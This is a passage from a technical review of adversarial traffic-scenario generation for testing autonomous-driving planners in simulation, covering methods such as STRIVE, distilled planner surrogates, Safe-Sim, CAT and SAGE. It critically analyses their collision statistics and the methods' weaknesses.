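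where $p$ is the probability under the prior. The weight $\alpha$ is only 0.00001, so the match matters far more than whether the ego vehicle drives like a typical road user.

One iteration of the attack goes as follows:

1. The decoder turns all the latent vectors into trajectories, including the stand-in for the ego vehicle.
2. The real planner drives through the scene among the other vehicles' new trajectories.
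3. The optimiser changes $z^{\text{plan}}$ to bring the stand-in closer to the path the planner has just driven.
4. The optimiser changes the other latent vectors to bring one of the vehicles closer to the stand-in.

The search runs for 200 iterations and therefore needs about 200 planner rollouts. With the rule-based planner and ten vehicles in the scene, this takes six or seven minutes.

Because the decoder passes information between vehicles, moving the cut-in car also moves the stand-in. This gives STRIVE an indirect path, but the network learned the stand-in's reaction from nuScenes traffic. The fit corrects where the stand-in goes in the current scene, but not how it would respond to a different one.

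In the earlier braking example, the car ahead brakes and falls back 1.75 metres, and the ego vehicle falls back $k$ metres for each of those metres. Suppose $k$ is 0.8 for the real planner and 0.4 for the traffic model used as a surrogate. With the real planner, the gap shrinks by 0.35 metres, but the surrogate's gradient gives 1.05 metres, even if the two ego trajectories were identical before the change. KING's direct path, which ignores the ego vehicle's reaction, would give 1.75 metres. A surrogate with the wrong reaction can therefore still be better than one with no reaction, provided the planner responds at least roughly as other drivers do.

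### Which vehicle crashes, and when

STRIVE does not pick an adversarial agent in advance. Its collision loss covers every vehicle $i$ at every moment $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \delta^i_t\,\big\|y^i_t - \hat{y}^{\text{plan}}_t\big\|^2, \qquad \delta^i_t = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|y^i_t - \hat{y}^{\text{plan}}_t\|\big)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s}\exp\!\big(-\|y^j_s - \hat{y}^{\text{plan}}_s\|\big)}$$

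Here $y$ is a position, and the weights $\delta$ add up to 1. Suppose the cut-in car is 5 metres from the stand-in at its closest and 6 metres away half a second later, and a van never comes closer than 10 metres. If everything else is much further away, the three weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so nearly all of the gradient goes to the cut-in car around its closest approach. If the van comes closer in a later iteration, the weight shifts to the van.

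It also avoids the fault in KING's cost that pulls a car back after it has passed the ego vehicle.

The weights also set each vehicle's penalty for improbable motion, which is 200 times weaker for a vehicle almost certain to be the attacker than for one far from the potential collision. Rempe and colleagues weakened the attacker's penalty because their training data contains no collisions, so a strong penalty made it hard for the attacker to cause one.

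They set $\delta$ to zero for vehicles behind the ego vehicle to avoid deliberate rear-end crashes. The optimiser sometimes still caused rear-end crashes by making a car in front brake suddenly, so that the planner braked and another car hit the ego vehicle from behind. They added a further penalty to discourage such crashes.

An ablation with the rule-based planner shows the effect of the soft choice. With some of the other plausibility terms removed from the loss, 30.5% of scenes ended in a collision. Removing $\delta$ as well, so that every vehicle attacked at every moment, raised the figure to 45.9%. But the share of crashes that the ego vehicle could have avoided fell from 76.1% to 58.1%, and the attackers' average acceleration rose by half.

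### What STRIVE found

With the full loss, STRIVE made the rule-based planner collide in 27.4% of 496 scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before modification. Rempe and colleagues had selected these scenes from 1,200 clips because a crash looked possible. They sampled 20 continuations of each clip from the traffic model and kept the clip if another vehicle came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle, was not behind it and was not separated from it by undrivable ground. The planner therefore collided in about 136 scenes, or 11% of the original 1,200.

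Later re-runs of STRIVE on rule-based planners give very different collision rates. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model*, used the official code and got 22.69%, taking about ten minutes per scene. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDiffuser*, got 10.33%, barely above the 8.45% they measured with recorded traffic and no attack. They ran 20 rounds of optimisation, a tenth of the original number. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (2023) reports only 4.3%, probably in part because its comparison started every method from the same scenes, without STRIVE's filter. A collision rate for STRIVE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting scenes and the number of iterations.

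At the end of the search, the surrogate tracked the rule-based planner with a position error of 1.23 metres. When it tracked a replayed human trajectory, which never reacts, the error was 0.28 metres. Rempe and colleagues consider 1.23 metres reasonable for a car 4.08 metres long, but an error that size can easily separate a collision from a near miss. The error doesn't produce false crashes, because the real planner drives in every iteration. However, they measured it only in scenes where the attack had succeeded and the crash was avoidable. The surrogate may have been much less accurate in the scenes where the search failed, and this may be why the search failed.

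Rempe and colleagues measured a 40-fold slowdown when they used finite differences instead of a surrogate, which roughly matches the increase in rollouts. Changing 24 controls one at a time takes 25 rollouts per step, so the 300 steps in that version take 7,500 rollouts, or 37.5 times STRIVE's 200. The slowdown does not show that a surrogate is more efficient than black-box search, because Bayesian optimisation needed only 75 queries per scene in AdvSim, and Rempe and colleagues acknowledge that the black-box methods in earlier work are more efficient than the version they timed.

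The crashes exposed a real flaw in the planner. It cannot swerve out of its lane under any settings, and head-on collisions were the most common type. Retuning its settings on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial scenes reduced the collision rate on new adversarial scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. A planner with two groups of settings and a learned switch between them had collision rates of 54.3% on the new adversarial scenes and 4.6% on ordinary ones.

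### Why copy only the planning head?

STRIVE's procedure would be impractical for a camera-based planner because, at 1.4 GPU-hours per rendered clip, 200 runs of the planner would take 280 GPU-hours per scene. Seyam and colleagues therefore leave the real planner out of the search and attack a surrogate that takes object positions instead of images. This makes sense only if the planner crashes because it plans badly, not because it fails to detect other cars, so they checked that first.

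They used the closed-loop tests from *NeuroNCAP* (2024), which start from about 20 seconds of real driving and add a car on a collision course. The car is stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, drifts into the lane from the opposite direction, or crosses from the side. They counted the car as detected if the planner's own perception had a recall of at least 0.5 for it at distances of 5 to 35 metres. For DiffusionDrive, the episodes divide as follows:

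| Scenario | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Frontal | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the threat in 95.9% of its collisions (the overall row), and SparseDrive, the other camera-based planner in the study, had done so in 95.8%. Detection was about as common in episodes without a crash, at 92%, so missed cars cannot explain most of the collisions. Missed detections do seem to matter in frontal encounters, where DiffusionDrive crashed in roughly 80% of the episodes in which it missed the car, compared with 56% of those in which it detected it.

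A planner can also detect a car but misjudge its speed or direction, and this analysis would count the resulting crash as a planning failure. So the share of collisions that begin with a perception error is probably higher than 4.1%, though nothing in the data suggests it is most of them.

### A frozen head behind a small adapter

The planning head, the last part of the network, turns features into a trajectory. In *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the perception part condenses the camera images into a list of numbers for each nearby road user and each map element, and another for the ego vehicle. The head relates these lists to each other and generates several trajectories for each command (turn left, turn right or go straight). It then sets the score of any trajectory that would hit another road user's predicted path to zero, and picks the trajectory with the highest score.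 According to *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), DiffusionDrive's head starts from a set of typical trajectories with added noise, refines them in a few steps and scores each result.

Seyam and colleagues copy this head with its weights and never change them. In front of it they put an adapter $A_\theta$, which replaces the whole of perception:

$$\hat{\pi}(b) = f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\theta(b)\big)$$

The input $b$ is the true state of the scene. It contains the boxes and past motion of the other road users, the lanes, the ego vehicle's state and the navigation command. The adapter turns $b$ into features like those the head normally receives. It has 0.83 million parameters, about 1% as many as either planner.

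To train it, they run the real planner on nuScenes and record the features $c$ that its perception produces and the trajectory $\tau$ that its head outputs. They take $b$ from the dataset's annotations of the same moments. The adapter then learns to minimise

$$\lambda_f\,\|A_\theta(b) - c\|^2 + \lambda_t\,\|\hat{\pi}(b) - \tau\|^2,$$

with $\lambda_f = 1$ and $\lambda_t = 0.1$. This kind of training, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output, is called distillation. Matching the features alone would treat every number in $c$ as equally important, although the head may ignore some and react strongly to others. The trajectory term penalises the errors that change the plan.

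*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) had already replaced an object detector with a surrogate and passed the surrogate's output to an unchanged planner, to make large-scale testing more efficient. That surrogate imitates the detector's final output, whereas the adapter has to imitate internal features that only someone with the weights can record.

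Freezing the head doesn't guarantee that the surrogate reacts like the planner, because the gradient also passes through the adapter. If the adapter's features barely change when a car moves half a metre, the gradient will be small no matter how sensitive the planner's head is.

### Searching for varied attacks

The main term in the attack's objective function pulls the adversarial car towards the ego path that the surrogate predicts, and another makes the two vehicles reach the meeting point at the same time. Other terms keep the adversarial car on the road, clear of other road users and within realistic limits on steering, acceleration and jerk.

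Repeated runs of such an optimiser tend to find the same crash. Seyam and colleagues therefore place the optimiser inside MAP-Elites, an algorithm from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) that looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best one. The user chooses features that distinguish the solutions and divides their ranges into a grid. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored solution, varies it at random and finds which cell the result belongs to. It stores the new solution if that cell is empty or holds a worse one.

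The grid divides the time gap at contact into five ranges and the angle of approach into five. Each cell keeps the attack that brings the car closest to the ego vehicle. A fast crossing from the side cannot displace a slow cut-in, which belongs to a different cell. The search runs up to 60 optimisations per starting scene and stops early after 15 without progress.

At the end, however, Seyam and colleagues keep only the closest attack from each grid, so the final 50 scenes leave out most of the variety in the other cells. These scenes differ mainly because they start from different recordings. The grid may still help the optimiser escape poor solutions, but they report no search without it for comparison.

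The attacks fell into six types that nobody had specified. Attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and cars braking in front.

Finding 50 scenes with the surrogate took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, or 36 minutes per scene. The estimate of 4,300 GPU-hours for a search with the real planner favors that method, because it allows only about 60 candidates per scene, and each of the surrogate's 60 has already been through 40 gradient steps. The surrogate's scenes still need rendering before the real planner can use them, which adds 70 GPU-hours and brings the total to 100.

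### How often is the surrogate right?

Seyam and colleagues compared each surrogate with its planner on 5,119 ordinary nuScenes samples. SparseDrive's surrogate deviated from the planner by 0.620 metres on average, and DiffusionDrive's by 0.643. They judge these figures against the planners' own deviations from the human driver, which were 0.609 metres for SparseDrive and 0.575 for DiffusionDrive.

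A surrogate that replayed the human driver's path would deviate from SparseDrive by 0.609 metres, slightly less than the distilled surrogate does. The average distance therefore gives no evidence that the distilled surrogate has captured anything specific to the planner.

The comparison of collisions is much more convincing. It asks whether the surrogate's plan and the real planner's plan each lead to a collision within three seconds. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

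| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Samples where the planner's plan collides | 82 | 68 |
| Samples where the surrogate's plan collides | 78 | 55 |
| Samples where both collide | 47 | 37 |
| Precision | 0.603 | 0.673 |
| Recall | 0.573 | 0.544 |

Precision is the fraction of the surrogate's collisions that also occur with the real planner. Random guessing would give a precision of about 0.015, so the surrogate clearly reproduces some of the planner's mistakes. Recall, the fraction of the planner's collisions that the surrogate reproduces, is only slightly above half.

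These samples come from ordinary driving, whereas an optimiser searches for scenes in which the surrogate does badly. In some of those scenes, the surrogate will make errors that the planner doesn't. The rendered attacks are therefore a better test of precision. The original SparseDrive collided with the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes (64%), and DiffusionDrive in 26 of its 50 (52%). With so few scenes, these rates are compatible with the precision on ordinary driving. The results are also effectively open-loop, because the clips were rendered beforehand and the planner's decisions could not change them.

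### Retraining on the scenes

Seyam and colleagues pair each attack with a safe escape trajectory and use the pairs to train the real planning head, mixed with ordinary nuScenes data. The adversarial scenes make up about 14% of the training samples, and perception stays fixed. The table gives closed-loop collision rates in NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs, for several types of additional scene:

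| Additional training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from a displaced ego position, no attacker | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks found through the surrogate | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Performance in ordinary driving changed little. On nuScenes, both planners' collision rates fell very slightly, and SparseDrive's average distance from the human path grew from 0.609 to 0.668 metres.

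Part of the advantage comes from the escape trajectories rather than the attacks. With the same type of escape label added to the scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 30.8% instead of 34.3%. That accounts for 6.7 points of the total 18.3-point reduction and leaves 11.6 for the choice of attack. Some of those 11.6 points may reflect a wider range of situations, since the scripted scenes contain no cars that cross or cut in, and DiffusionDrive improved most in side encounters, where its score rose from 2.8 to 4.4 out of 5. But the wider range cannot explain all of the difference, because each planner gained more from scenes made against itself than from scenes made against the other.

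### Failures that the surrogate does not reproduce

STRIVE and the distilled surrogate share a weakness that better optimisation cannot fix. The gradient leads the search towards scenes in which the surrogate's ego vehicle crashes, so nothing guides it towards scenes in which only the real planner would crash.

A surrogate can agree with the planner on almost every sample and still miss many of its failures, because failures are rare. DiffusionDrive and its surrogate disagree about whether there is a collision in about 49 of the 5,119 samples, or 1%, but 31 of those are real collisions that the surrogate misses, nearly half of all real collisions. Seyam and colleagues accept this because missed failures only reduce the variety of their training data. The limitation is much more serious for a tester who wants to know how a planner can fail.

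Their own results may contain an example. DiffusionDrive crashes in 57% of the frontal encounters in NeuroNCAP, but the search almost never produced a head-on attack against it. Most of the attacks were cut-ins, which they attribute to a weakness in DiffusionDrive because the same search found a wider mix of attacks against SparseDrive. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the frontal crash rate. It is at least as likely that the surrogate handles oncoming cars better than the planner does, or that selecting the closest attack favours cut-ins. Frontal encounters also remained the hardest category after retraining. A lack of head-on training scenes cannot be the whole explanation, because SparseDrive's scenes included them and its frontal score improved by less.

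The two methods have different weaknesses. STRIVE runs the real planner in every iteration, so any large difference between it and the stand-in is noticed. But the decoder learned from recorded traffic and may be unable to imitate a planner that stops for no reason or hesitates when other drivers wouldn't. The distilled surrogate preserves the planner's unusual behavior to the extent that the head produces it. However, its adapter learned from ordinary driving and has to work in dangerous scenes that were rare in its training data. The adapter also receives true positions, so the surrogate cannot reveal a crash that depends on the cameras detecting a car too late.

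An experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests roughly how much an attack weakens when the stand-in matches the planner poorly. They ran a version of AdvSim against a rule-based planner and caused collisions in 18.54% of scenes. When they searched with one of two learned driving models instead and then tested the rule-based planner on the resulting scenes, it collided in 16.20% and 15.96% of them. The collision rate with recorded traffic alone was 8.45%, so using a stand-in reduced the increase caused by the attack by about a quarter.

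A tester can try to measure and reduce the mismatch. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) trains a surrogate to predict a rollout's score and calculates a bound on the surrogate's error. If the bound is too loose, the algorithm runs the real system on more random scenes and on scenes where the surrogate predicts an extremely high or low score, then retrains the surrogate. The bound is statistical, so the error can exceed it in a chosen fraction of scenes. If that fraction is 1% and the planner fails in 1.3% of scenes, most of the failures could be in scenes where the error exceeds the bound.

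For a camera-based planner, every extra run also needs a rendered clip. Seyam and colleagues rendered only the attacks that had come closest to the ego vehicle in the search. With another 70 GPU-hours, they could render 50 attacks that the surrogate had avoided and count how often the real planner crashed. This would directly estimate how many failures the search misses.

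## Learned traffic models that steer an adversary against an unseen planner

A tester who cannot copy the planner can use a model trained on recorded traffic to generate the cut-in car's motion, while only observing where the ego vehicle goes. STRIVE also moves the other cars with a learned traffic model, but it fits a differentiable stand-in for the ego vehicle as well. The methods below have no stand-in, but they still need a forecast of the ego vehicle's next few seconds to determine where to steer the cut-in car. They differ mostly in where that forecast comes from.

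### How guided diffusion generates a dangerous trajectory

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the tester takes a recorded trajectory $\tau_0$ and mixes it with random numbers $\epsilon$ from a standard bell curve:

$$\tau_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\tau_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $k$ rises from 1 to $K$, $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $\tau_K$ is almost pure noise. A network receives the noisy trajectory, the map, and the recent motion of nearby cars, and learns to estimate the clean trajectory.

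To generate a new trajectory, the tester starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean trajectory, the algorithm uses that estimate to make the current trajectory slightly less noisy, and the two steps repeat until no noise is left. Different starting noise gives different trajectories, so in the same scene the model may generate a car that stays in its lane or one that changes lanes.

*Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (2022) used such a model to make simulated traffic follow a user's objectives. Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Sim*, turned the idea against a planner. At each denoising step, they shift the network's estimate $\hat\tau_0$ in the direction that lowers a cost $J$:

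$$\tilde\tau_0 = \hat\tau_0 - \alpha\,\Sigma_k\,\nabla_{\tau_k} J(\hat\tau_0)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift and $\Sigma_k$ is the noise variance at step $k$, so the shifts shrink as the trajectory gets cleaner. The gradient passes through the cost, the adversary's motion model and the denoising network, and computing it requires no derivative of the planner.

The later denoising steps adjust the shifted trajectory to fit what the network learned from traffic. If a shift moves one point of the path half a metre to the right, the network tends to move the neighbouring points too, which produces a turn instead of a kink.

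### Safe-Sim

In Safe-Sim, the diffusion model controls every vehicle except the ego vehicle. It generates accelerations and turning rates, which a simple motion model converts into positions. Unlike the bicycle model, this motion model takes the turning rate as a direct input, so its equations allow a stationary car to spin, and only the learned diffusion model makes this less likely.

The planner and the other vehicles all replan twice a second. If the ego vehicle brakes for the cut-in, the adversary can account for the braking in its next trajectory, which KING's adversary cannot do.

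The adversary's cost combines its distance to the ego vehicle, the relative speed and a time-to-collision term:

$$J_{\text{ttc}} = -\sum_t \exp\!\left(-\frac{t_{\text{col}}(t)^2}{2\lambda_t} - \frac{d_{\text{col}}(t)^2}{2\lambda_d}\right)$$

At each moment $t$, the formula projects both cars forward at their current velocities to find the time $t_{\text{col}}$ until they are closest and the distance $d_{\text{col}}$ between them at that point. The constants $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_d$ set how quickly the danger decreases as either value grows.

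Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 15 metres per second. The cut-in car is 10 metres ahead and 3.7 metres to the left, and it moves forward at 12 metres per second and to the right at 1.5. The formula predicts that the cars will be closest in 3.2 seconds, with their centres 1.2 metres apart, which would be a crash. If the cut-in car slows to a forward speed of 9 metres per second, that distance stays the same but the time falls to 1.7 seconds, which lowers the cost. A cost based on the closest distance alone would be the same for both manoeuvres.

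Two other terms keep vehicles near their routes and away from each other. (The published distance term has a minus sign that would push the adversary away from the ego vehicle under the paper's update rule. This is presumably a mistake.) The tester generates several trajectories and uses the one with the lowest cost.

A user can also choose the type of collision. A rule-based routine looks for a place where the two cars' lanes cross and drafts a path that should intersect the ego vehicle's projected plan there. The algorithm then adds noise to the draft, and the diffusion model denoises it. The more noise the algorithm adds, the more the traffic model, rather than the draft, shapes the result. In an ablation, this raised the variance of the point of impact from 1.62 to 5.44, while the variance of the collision speed fell.

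Chang and colleagues ran Safe-Sim and STRIVE against STRIVE's rule-based planner on nuScenes. The adversary collided with the planner in 43.2% of scenes with Safe-Sim and 36.4% with STRIVE. These percentages are consistent with a test of 44 scenes, which would make the difference three scenes. Safe-Sim was about four times as fast, taking 104 seconds per scene compared with 427 for STRIVE. Its motion statistics were also closer to those of real traffic, with a deviation of 0.38 compared with 0.85.

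Chang and colleagues then tested five planners, including PDM-Closed, the winner of the 2023 nuPlan challenge. The adversary hit PDM-Closed in 26.9% of scenes, but PDM-Closed collided with other traffic in 50.7%. Three of the remaining four planners also collided more often with other traffic than with the adversary. The comparison doesn't include traffic without an adversary, so it is unclear how many of these crashes the attack caused. They also report crashes that were not the ego vehicle's fault, and adversaries that hit another car before reaching the ego vehicle.

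### A diffusion planner tested by a diffusion adversary

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses one kind of diffusion model both to drive the ego vehicle and to attack it. The paper tests two planners. Diffusion Planner is an existing system that generates the ego vehicle's plan together with forecasts for nearby vehicles. SSDS-DP is the paper's own version, which combines scene and trajectory information earlier in the network.

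The tests run in closed loop in nuPlan. In each scene, the tester picks one adversary by hand, and the guided diffusion model drives it. The other vehicles follow a car-following model, and pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded motion. At each step, the diffusion model receives the map and everyone's past motion and predicts the vehicles' trajectories jointly. A controller and a bicycle model turn the adversary's trajectory into motion. The attack treats the ego planner as a black box and uses only the ego vehicle's observed motion.

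Four functions steer the adversary:

- The time-to-collision function is similar to Safe-Sim's, but it compares the adversary's position at one moment with the ego vehicle's predicted position slightly later. With a lead of one second and an ego speed of 15 metres per second, the adversary aims about 15 metres further along the road. Pal and colleagues added the lead because aiming at the ego vehicle's current position tended to cause abrupt or unavoidable crashes.
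- The cut-in function is the average squared sideways distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. It switches on once the distance along the road between the two cars meets a set condition.
- The braking function penalises the adversary for travelling further than it would at a target speed, which falls at a fixed rate. If the target is 10 metres per second, a car that covers 26 metres in two seconds is 6 metres too far and gets a penalty of 36 for that moment. A car that covers 18 metres gets none.
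- The last function penalises leaving the drivable area.

The tester can also chain two functions. An adversary too far ahead to cause a conflict can brake until the gap is small enough and then cut in. Pal and colleagues used this combination of cutting in and braking for their main test, on 25 scenes from a set of 1,118:

| | Diffusion Planner | SSDS-DP |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score without an adversary | 80.49 | 84.65 |
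| nuPlan score with an adversary | 67.29 | 53.96 |
| At-fault collisions, without and with an adversary | 4% and 23% | 4% and 26% |
| Time to collision within bounds, without and with an adversary | 91% and 87% | 96% and 70% |

SSDS-DP scored higher than Diffusion Planner in normal traffic, but under attack its score fell by 31 points, while Diffusion Planner's fell by 13. In the examples Pal and colleagues describe, Diffusion Planner braked earlier and harder. Neither planner tried to steer around the adversary.

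The sample is too small to rank the two planners with much confidence. With 25 scenes, about three scenes scoring 0 instead of 100 would produce the 13-point gap, and the difference in at-fault collisions is about one scene. Percentages from 25 scenes should be multiples of 4, but most of these are not, and they fit a total of 23 better. The adversary also reacts to the planner it faces, so the two planners did not drive through identical scenes.

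Pal and colleagues picked the scenes by hand, using criteria for the cars' positions that they had set before testing either planner. They write that they "cannot fully rule out an unintentional selection bias". They conclude that a better benchmark score does not guarantee robustness, but SSDS-DP is not clearly the better planner on the benchmark. The versions tested here each won on three of the six nuPlan test sets, and Diffusion Planner won by larger margins.

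The model that forecasts the ego vehicle's motion is also more similar to the two planners than the term "black-box" suggests, since it belongs to the same family and was trained on the same dataset. Its forecasts may therefore be unusually accurate here, and a test on a rule-based planner would be more convincing. Forecast accuracy matters most for the time-to-collision function, which Pal and colleagues used at intersections. The cut-in and braking functions use the ego vehicle's lane and its distance from the adversary but have no collision term, so the main test is closer to a scripted manoeuvre with natural-looking motion than to a search for crashes.

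### CAT and the ego vehicle's last few drives

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is designed to generate new attacks continually while a driving policy is still learning. Spending minutes optimising a trajectory for each scene would be far too slow, so CAT selects a dangerous one from a list, using no gradients during the attack.

The method starts from Bayes' rule. Write $X$ for the map and the first second of the scene, $Y^{\text{adv}}$ for the adversary's future trajectory and $Y^{\text{ego}}$ for the ego vehicle's. The probability of a pair of futures, given that they end in a collision, is

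$$P(Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}} \mid \text{collision}, X) \;\propto\; P(Y^{\text{adv}} \mid X)\; P(Y^{\text{ego}} \mid Y^{\text{adv}}, X)\; P(\text{collision} \mid Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}}).$$

The first factor describes how likely the adversary's motion is in ordinary traffic, the second how the ego vehicle responds to it, and the third whether the two vehicles collide. The factorisation assumes that the ego vehicle responds to the adversary but not the reverse.

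For the first factor, CAT takes 32 candidate trajectories and their probabilities from DenseTNT, a network that predicts where vehicles will go. For the second, it uses the ego vehicle's last five rollouts in the same scene. Candidate $i$ then gets the score

$$P_i^{\text{adv}} \sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j^{\text{ego}}\, c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0.99^{k} & \text{if the cars first overlap at time step } k,\\ 0 & \text{if they never overlap.}\end{cases}$$

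Suppose the ego vehicle's five recorded paths each have a weight of 0.2 and a time step is a tenth of a second. A sharp cut-in with a probability of 0.05 hits four of the paths after three seconds and scores $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.74 = 0.030$. A gentle drift across the lane marking with a probability of 0.30 hits only one path, after five seconds, and scores $0.30 \times 0.2 \times 0.61 = 0.036$. CAT therefore selects the drift, although it would miss the ego vehicle on the other four paths.

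The score assumes that the ego vehicle will repeat one of its recent rollouts. The score's second factor should depend on the new attack, but the recorded rollouts were responses to earlier traffic. CAT partly corrects for this by adding each new rollout to the record, so later attacks take account of how the ego vehicle reacted to earlier ones.

CAT needs slightly more than the ego vehicle's path, because the published algorithm weights each rollout by the probability that the driving policy assigned to its actions. A tester could not get this probability from a sealed planner, but could weight all rollouts equally instead.

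Zhang and colleagues tested CAT on 100 scenes from the Waymo dataset, with three ways of driving the ego vehicle:

| Source of the other car's motion | Collisions, replayed human drive | Collisions, car-following model | Collisions, learned driver | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, no attack | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
| Attack that uses a learned forecast of the ego vehicle's reaction | 47% | 41% | 19% | 0.41 |
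| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153 |
| CAT with one recorded rollout | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.66 |
| CAT with five recorded rollouts | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.34 |

The attack with the learned forecast predicts how a typical road user would react to the adversary. It did much worse than CAT, so even an outdated record of this driver was more useful than a model of drivers in general. Extra rollouts raised the collision rate against the car-following model by 15 percentage points but did not help against the replayed human drive, which is the same every time.

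Training also worked better when the attacks targeted the driver's own recent behaviour. A driver trained this way crashed in 28% of new CAT scenes, compared with 37% for one trained on attacks that Zhang and colleagues generated in advance against the recorded human path, and 43% for one trained without attacks.

### When the ego vehicle does not repeat itself

Nie and colleagues' tests of SAGE, a generator trained to prioritise obeying the map, are less favourable to the assumption. On 370 Waymo scenes, they record the ego vehicle once in the original traffic, generate an attack on that path, and run the scene again with the ego vehicle free to react. CAT caused collisions in 94.85% of scenes when the ego vehicle replayed its path, but in only 30.33% when a learned policy drove it. Some of the drop may reflect a more careful driver, but an attack generated from the recorded path also cannot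 anticipate how the ego vehicle will respond to the adversary's new behaviour.

SAGE has the same weakness, with rates of 76.15% and 28.42%. Its contribution is control over how aggressive the adversary is. Nie and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the predictor that CAT uses, one mainly for danger and the other mainly for realism. They then average the weights of the two networks:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{danger}}$$

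A tester can choose any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 without further training. Against the replayed path, the collision rate was 16.26% at the most realistic setting, 50.41% in the middle and 76.15% at the most dangerous. Even at the most dangerous setting, SAGE's penalty for crossing lines was 1.08, compared with 9.08 for CAT. Against the learned driver, SAGE's success rate was within two percentage points of CAT's, and its line penalty was about a fifth of CAT's. A tester of a reactive planner would therefore lose little attack success by using SAGE instead of CAT.

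*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the crash, placing another car so that it overlaps the ego vehicle at a random moment on the ego vehicle's known path. The other car gets a random heading and a speed close to the ego vehicle's. A network then predicts that car's motion backwards in time, choosing among 1,089 combinations of acceleration and turning rate for each half-second. A filter removes cars that barely move or that turn too sharply.

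Adv-BMT caused collisions in 100% of cases, against 47% for CAT in the same comparison. That result is almost guaranteed because each attack begins with the two cars already in contact on a known path, so it does not measure how often a planner that can brake would fail. The filter is also lenient, allowing a curvature of 0.8 per metre, or a turning radius of 1.25 metres, while the BMW in the bicycle-model example needs almost 5 metres. Liu and colleagues also trained drivers against each method, with attacks aimed at the driver's recent rollouts. On Adv-BMT's own test scenes, the drivers trained with Adv-BMT and with CAT both crashed in 22% of runs, so Adv-BMT's much higher collision rate made no difference to this measure of safety.

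*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the ego vehicle's reaction by observing it. A small model trained on knowledge about real accidents first selects a collision type, one car to cause the crash and up to two others to limit the ego vehicle's room to escape. Hard rules remove candidate attacks that break traffic or physical limits, or in which a supporting car also collides. The tester then runs the planner on the chosen candidate. If the ego vehicle escapes, the method identifies the reason, ranks the candidates again and adjusts the final part of the attack.

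KG-ASG caused collisions in 92.60% of scenes with a replayed path. The feedback raised the success rate by 8.0 and 7.2 percentage points against two simpler controllers and by 14.0 against the "Expert" controller. These gains come from attacks that a single forecast had missed, and they require extra runs of the planner.

### The price of a learned traffic model and a written risk function

Both guided diffusion and CAT balance danger against probability. Pal and colleagues write the aim of guided sampling as

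$$p(\tau) \propto q(\tau)\,e^{-\beta E(\tau)},$$

where $q$ is the probability under the traffic model, $E$ is the risk function, with low values for dangerous motion, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If the traffic model considers staying in lane a thousand times as likely as a violent cut-in, the cut-in's $E$ must be lower by $\ln(1000)/\beta \approx 6.9/\beta$ before the sampler picks the two equally often. A planner that fails only when another driver does something very rare will therefore look safer than it is. Raising $\beta$ makes rare motions easier to reach, but the denoising network has seen few examples of them and may produce poor ones.

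In an ablation by Chang and colleagues, removing the terms that restrict vehicles to their routes and keep them apart raised Safe-Sim's collision rate from 23.9% to 53.5%, and the share of adversaries that left the road from 13.8% to 23.1%. The realism measure stayed at 0.58. It compares only accelerations and jerk with real traffic, so it does not detect when a car drives smoothly off the road. Pal and colleagues support the realism of their adversaries with a similar measure that also includes speed.

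A high probability under the traffic model does not guarantee sensible motion either. Nie and colleagues found that CAT sometimes chose trajectories in which a car spins on the spot, and that it scored worst of all the methods on their measure of unnatural behaviour. That measure favours SAGE, which they trained to do well on it, but spinning on the spot is a fault regardless of the measure. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), which applies a CAT-like score to planners that drive from sensor data, adds a jerk penalty to discourage abrupt motion.

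The risk function determines which failures the search looks for, and SAGE's can score a near miss above a late crash. Its reward for a crash is $10\,(1 - t/T)$, where $t$ is the time of the crash and $T$ is the length of the attack. Without a crash, the reward is $e^{-0.2 d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance in metres between the centres of the cars. In an eight-second attack, a crash after 7.9 seconds earns 0.125, while a near miss with the centres 2.5 metres apart earns 0.61. If the two trajectories are equally realistic, this gap is large enough that the near miss counts as the better attack when training the danger-focused copy.

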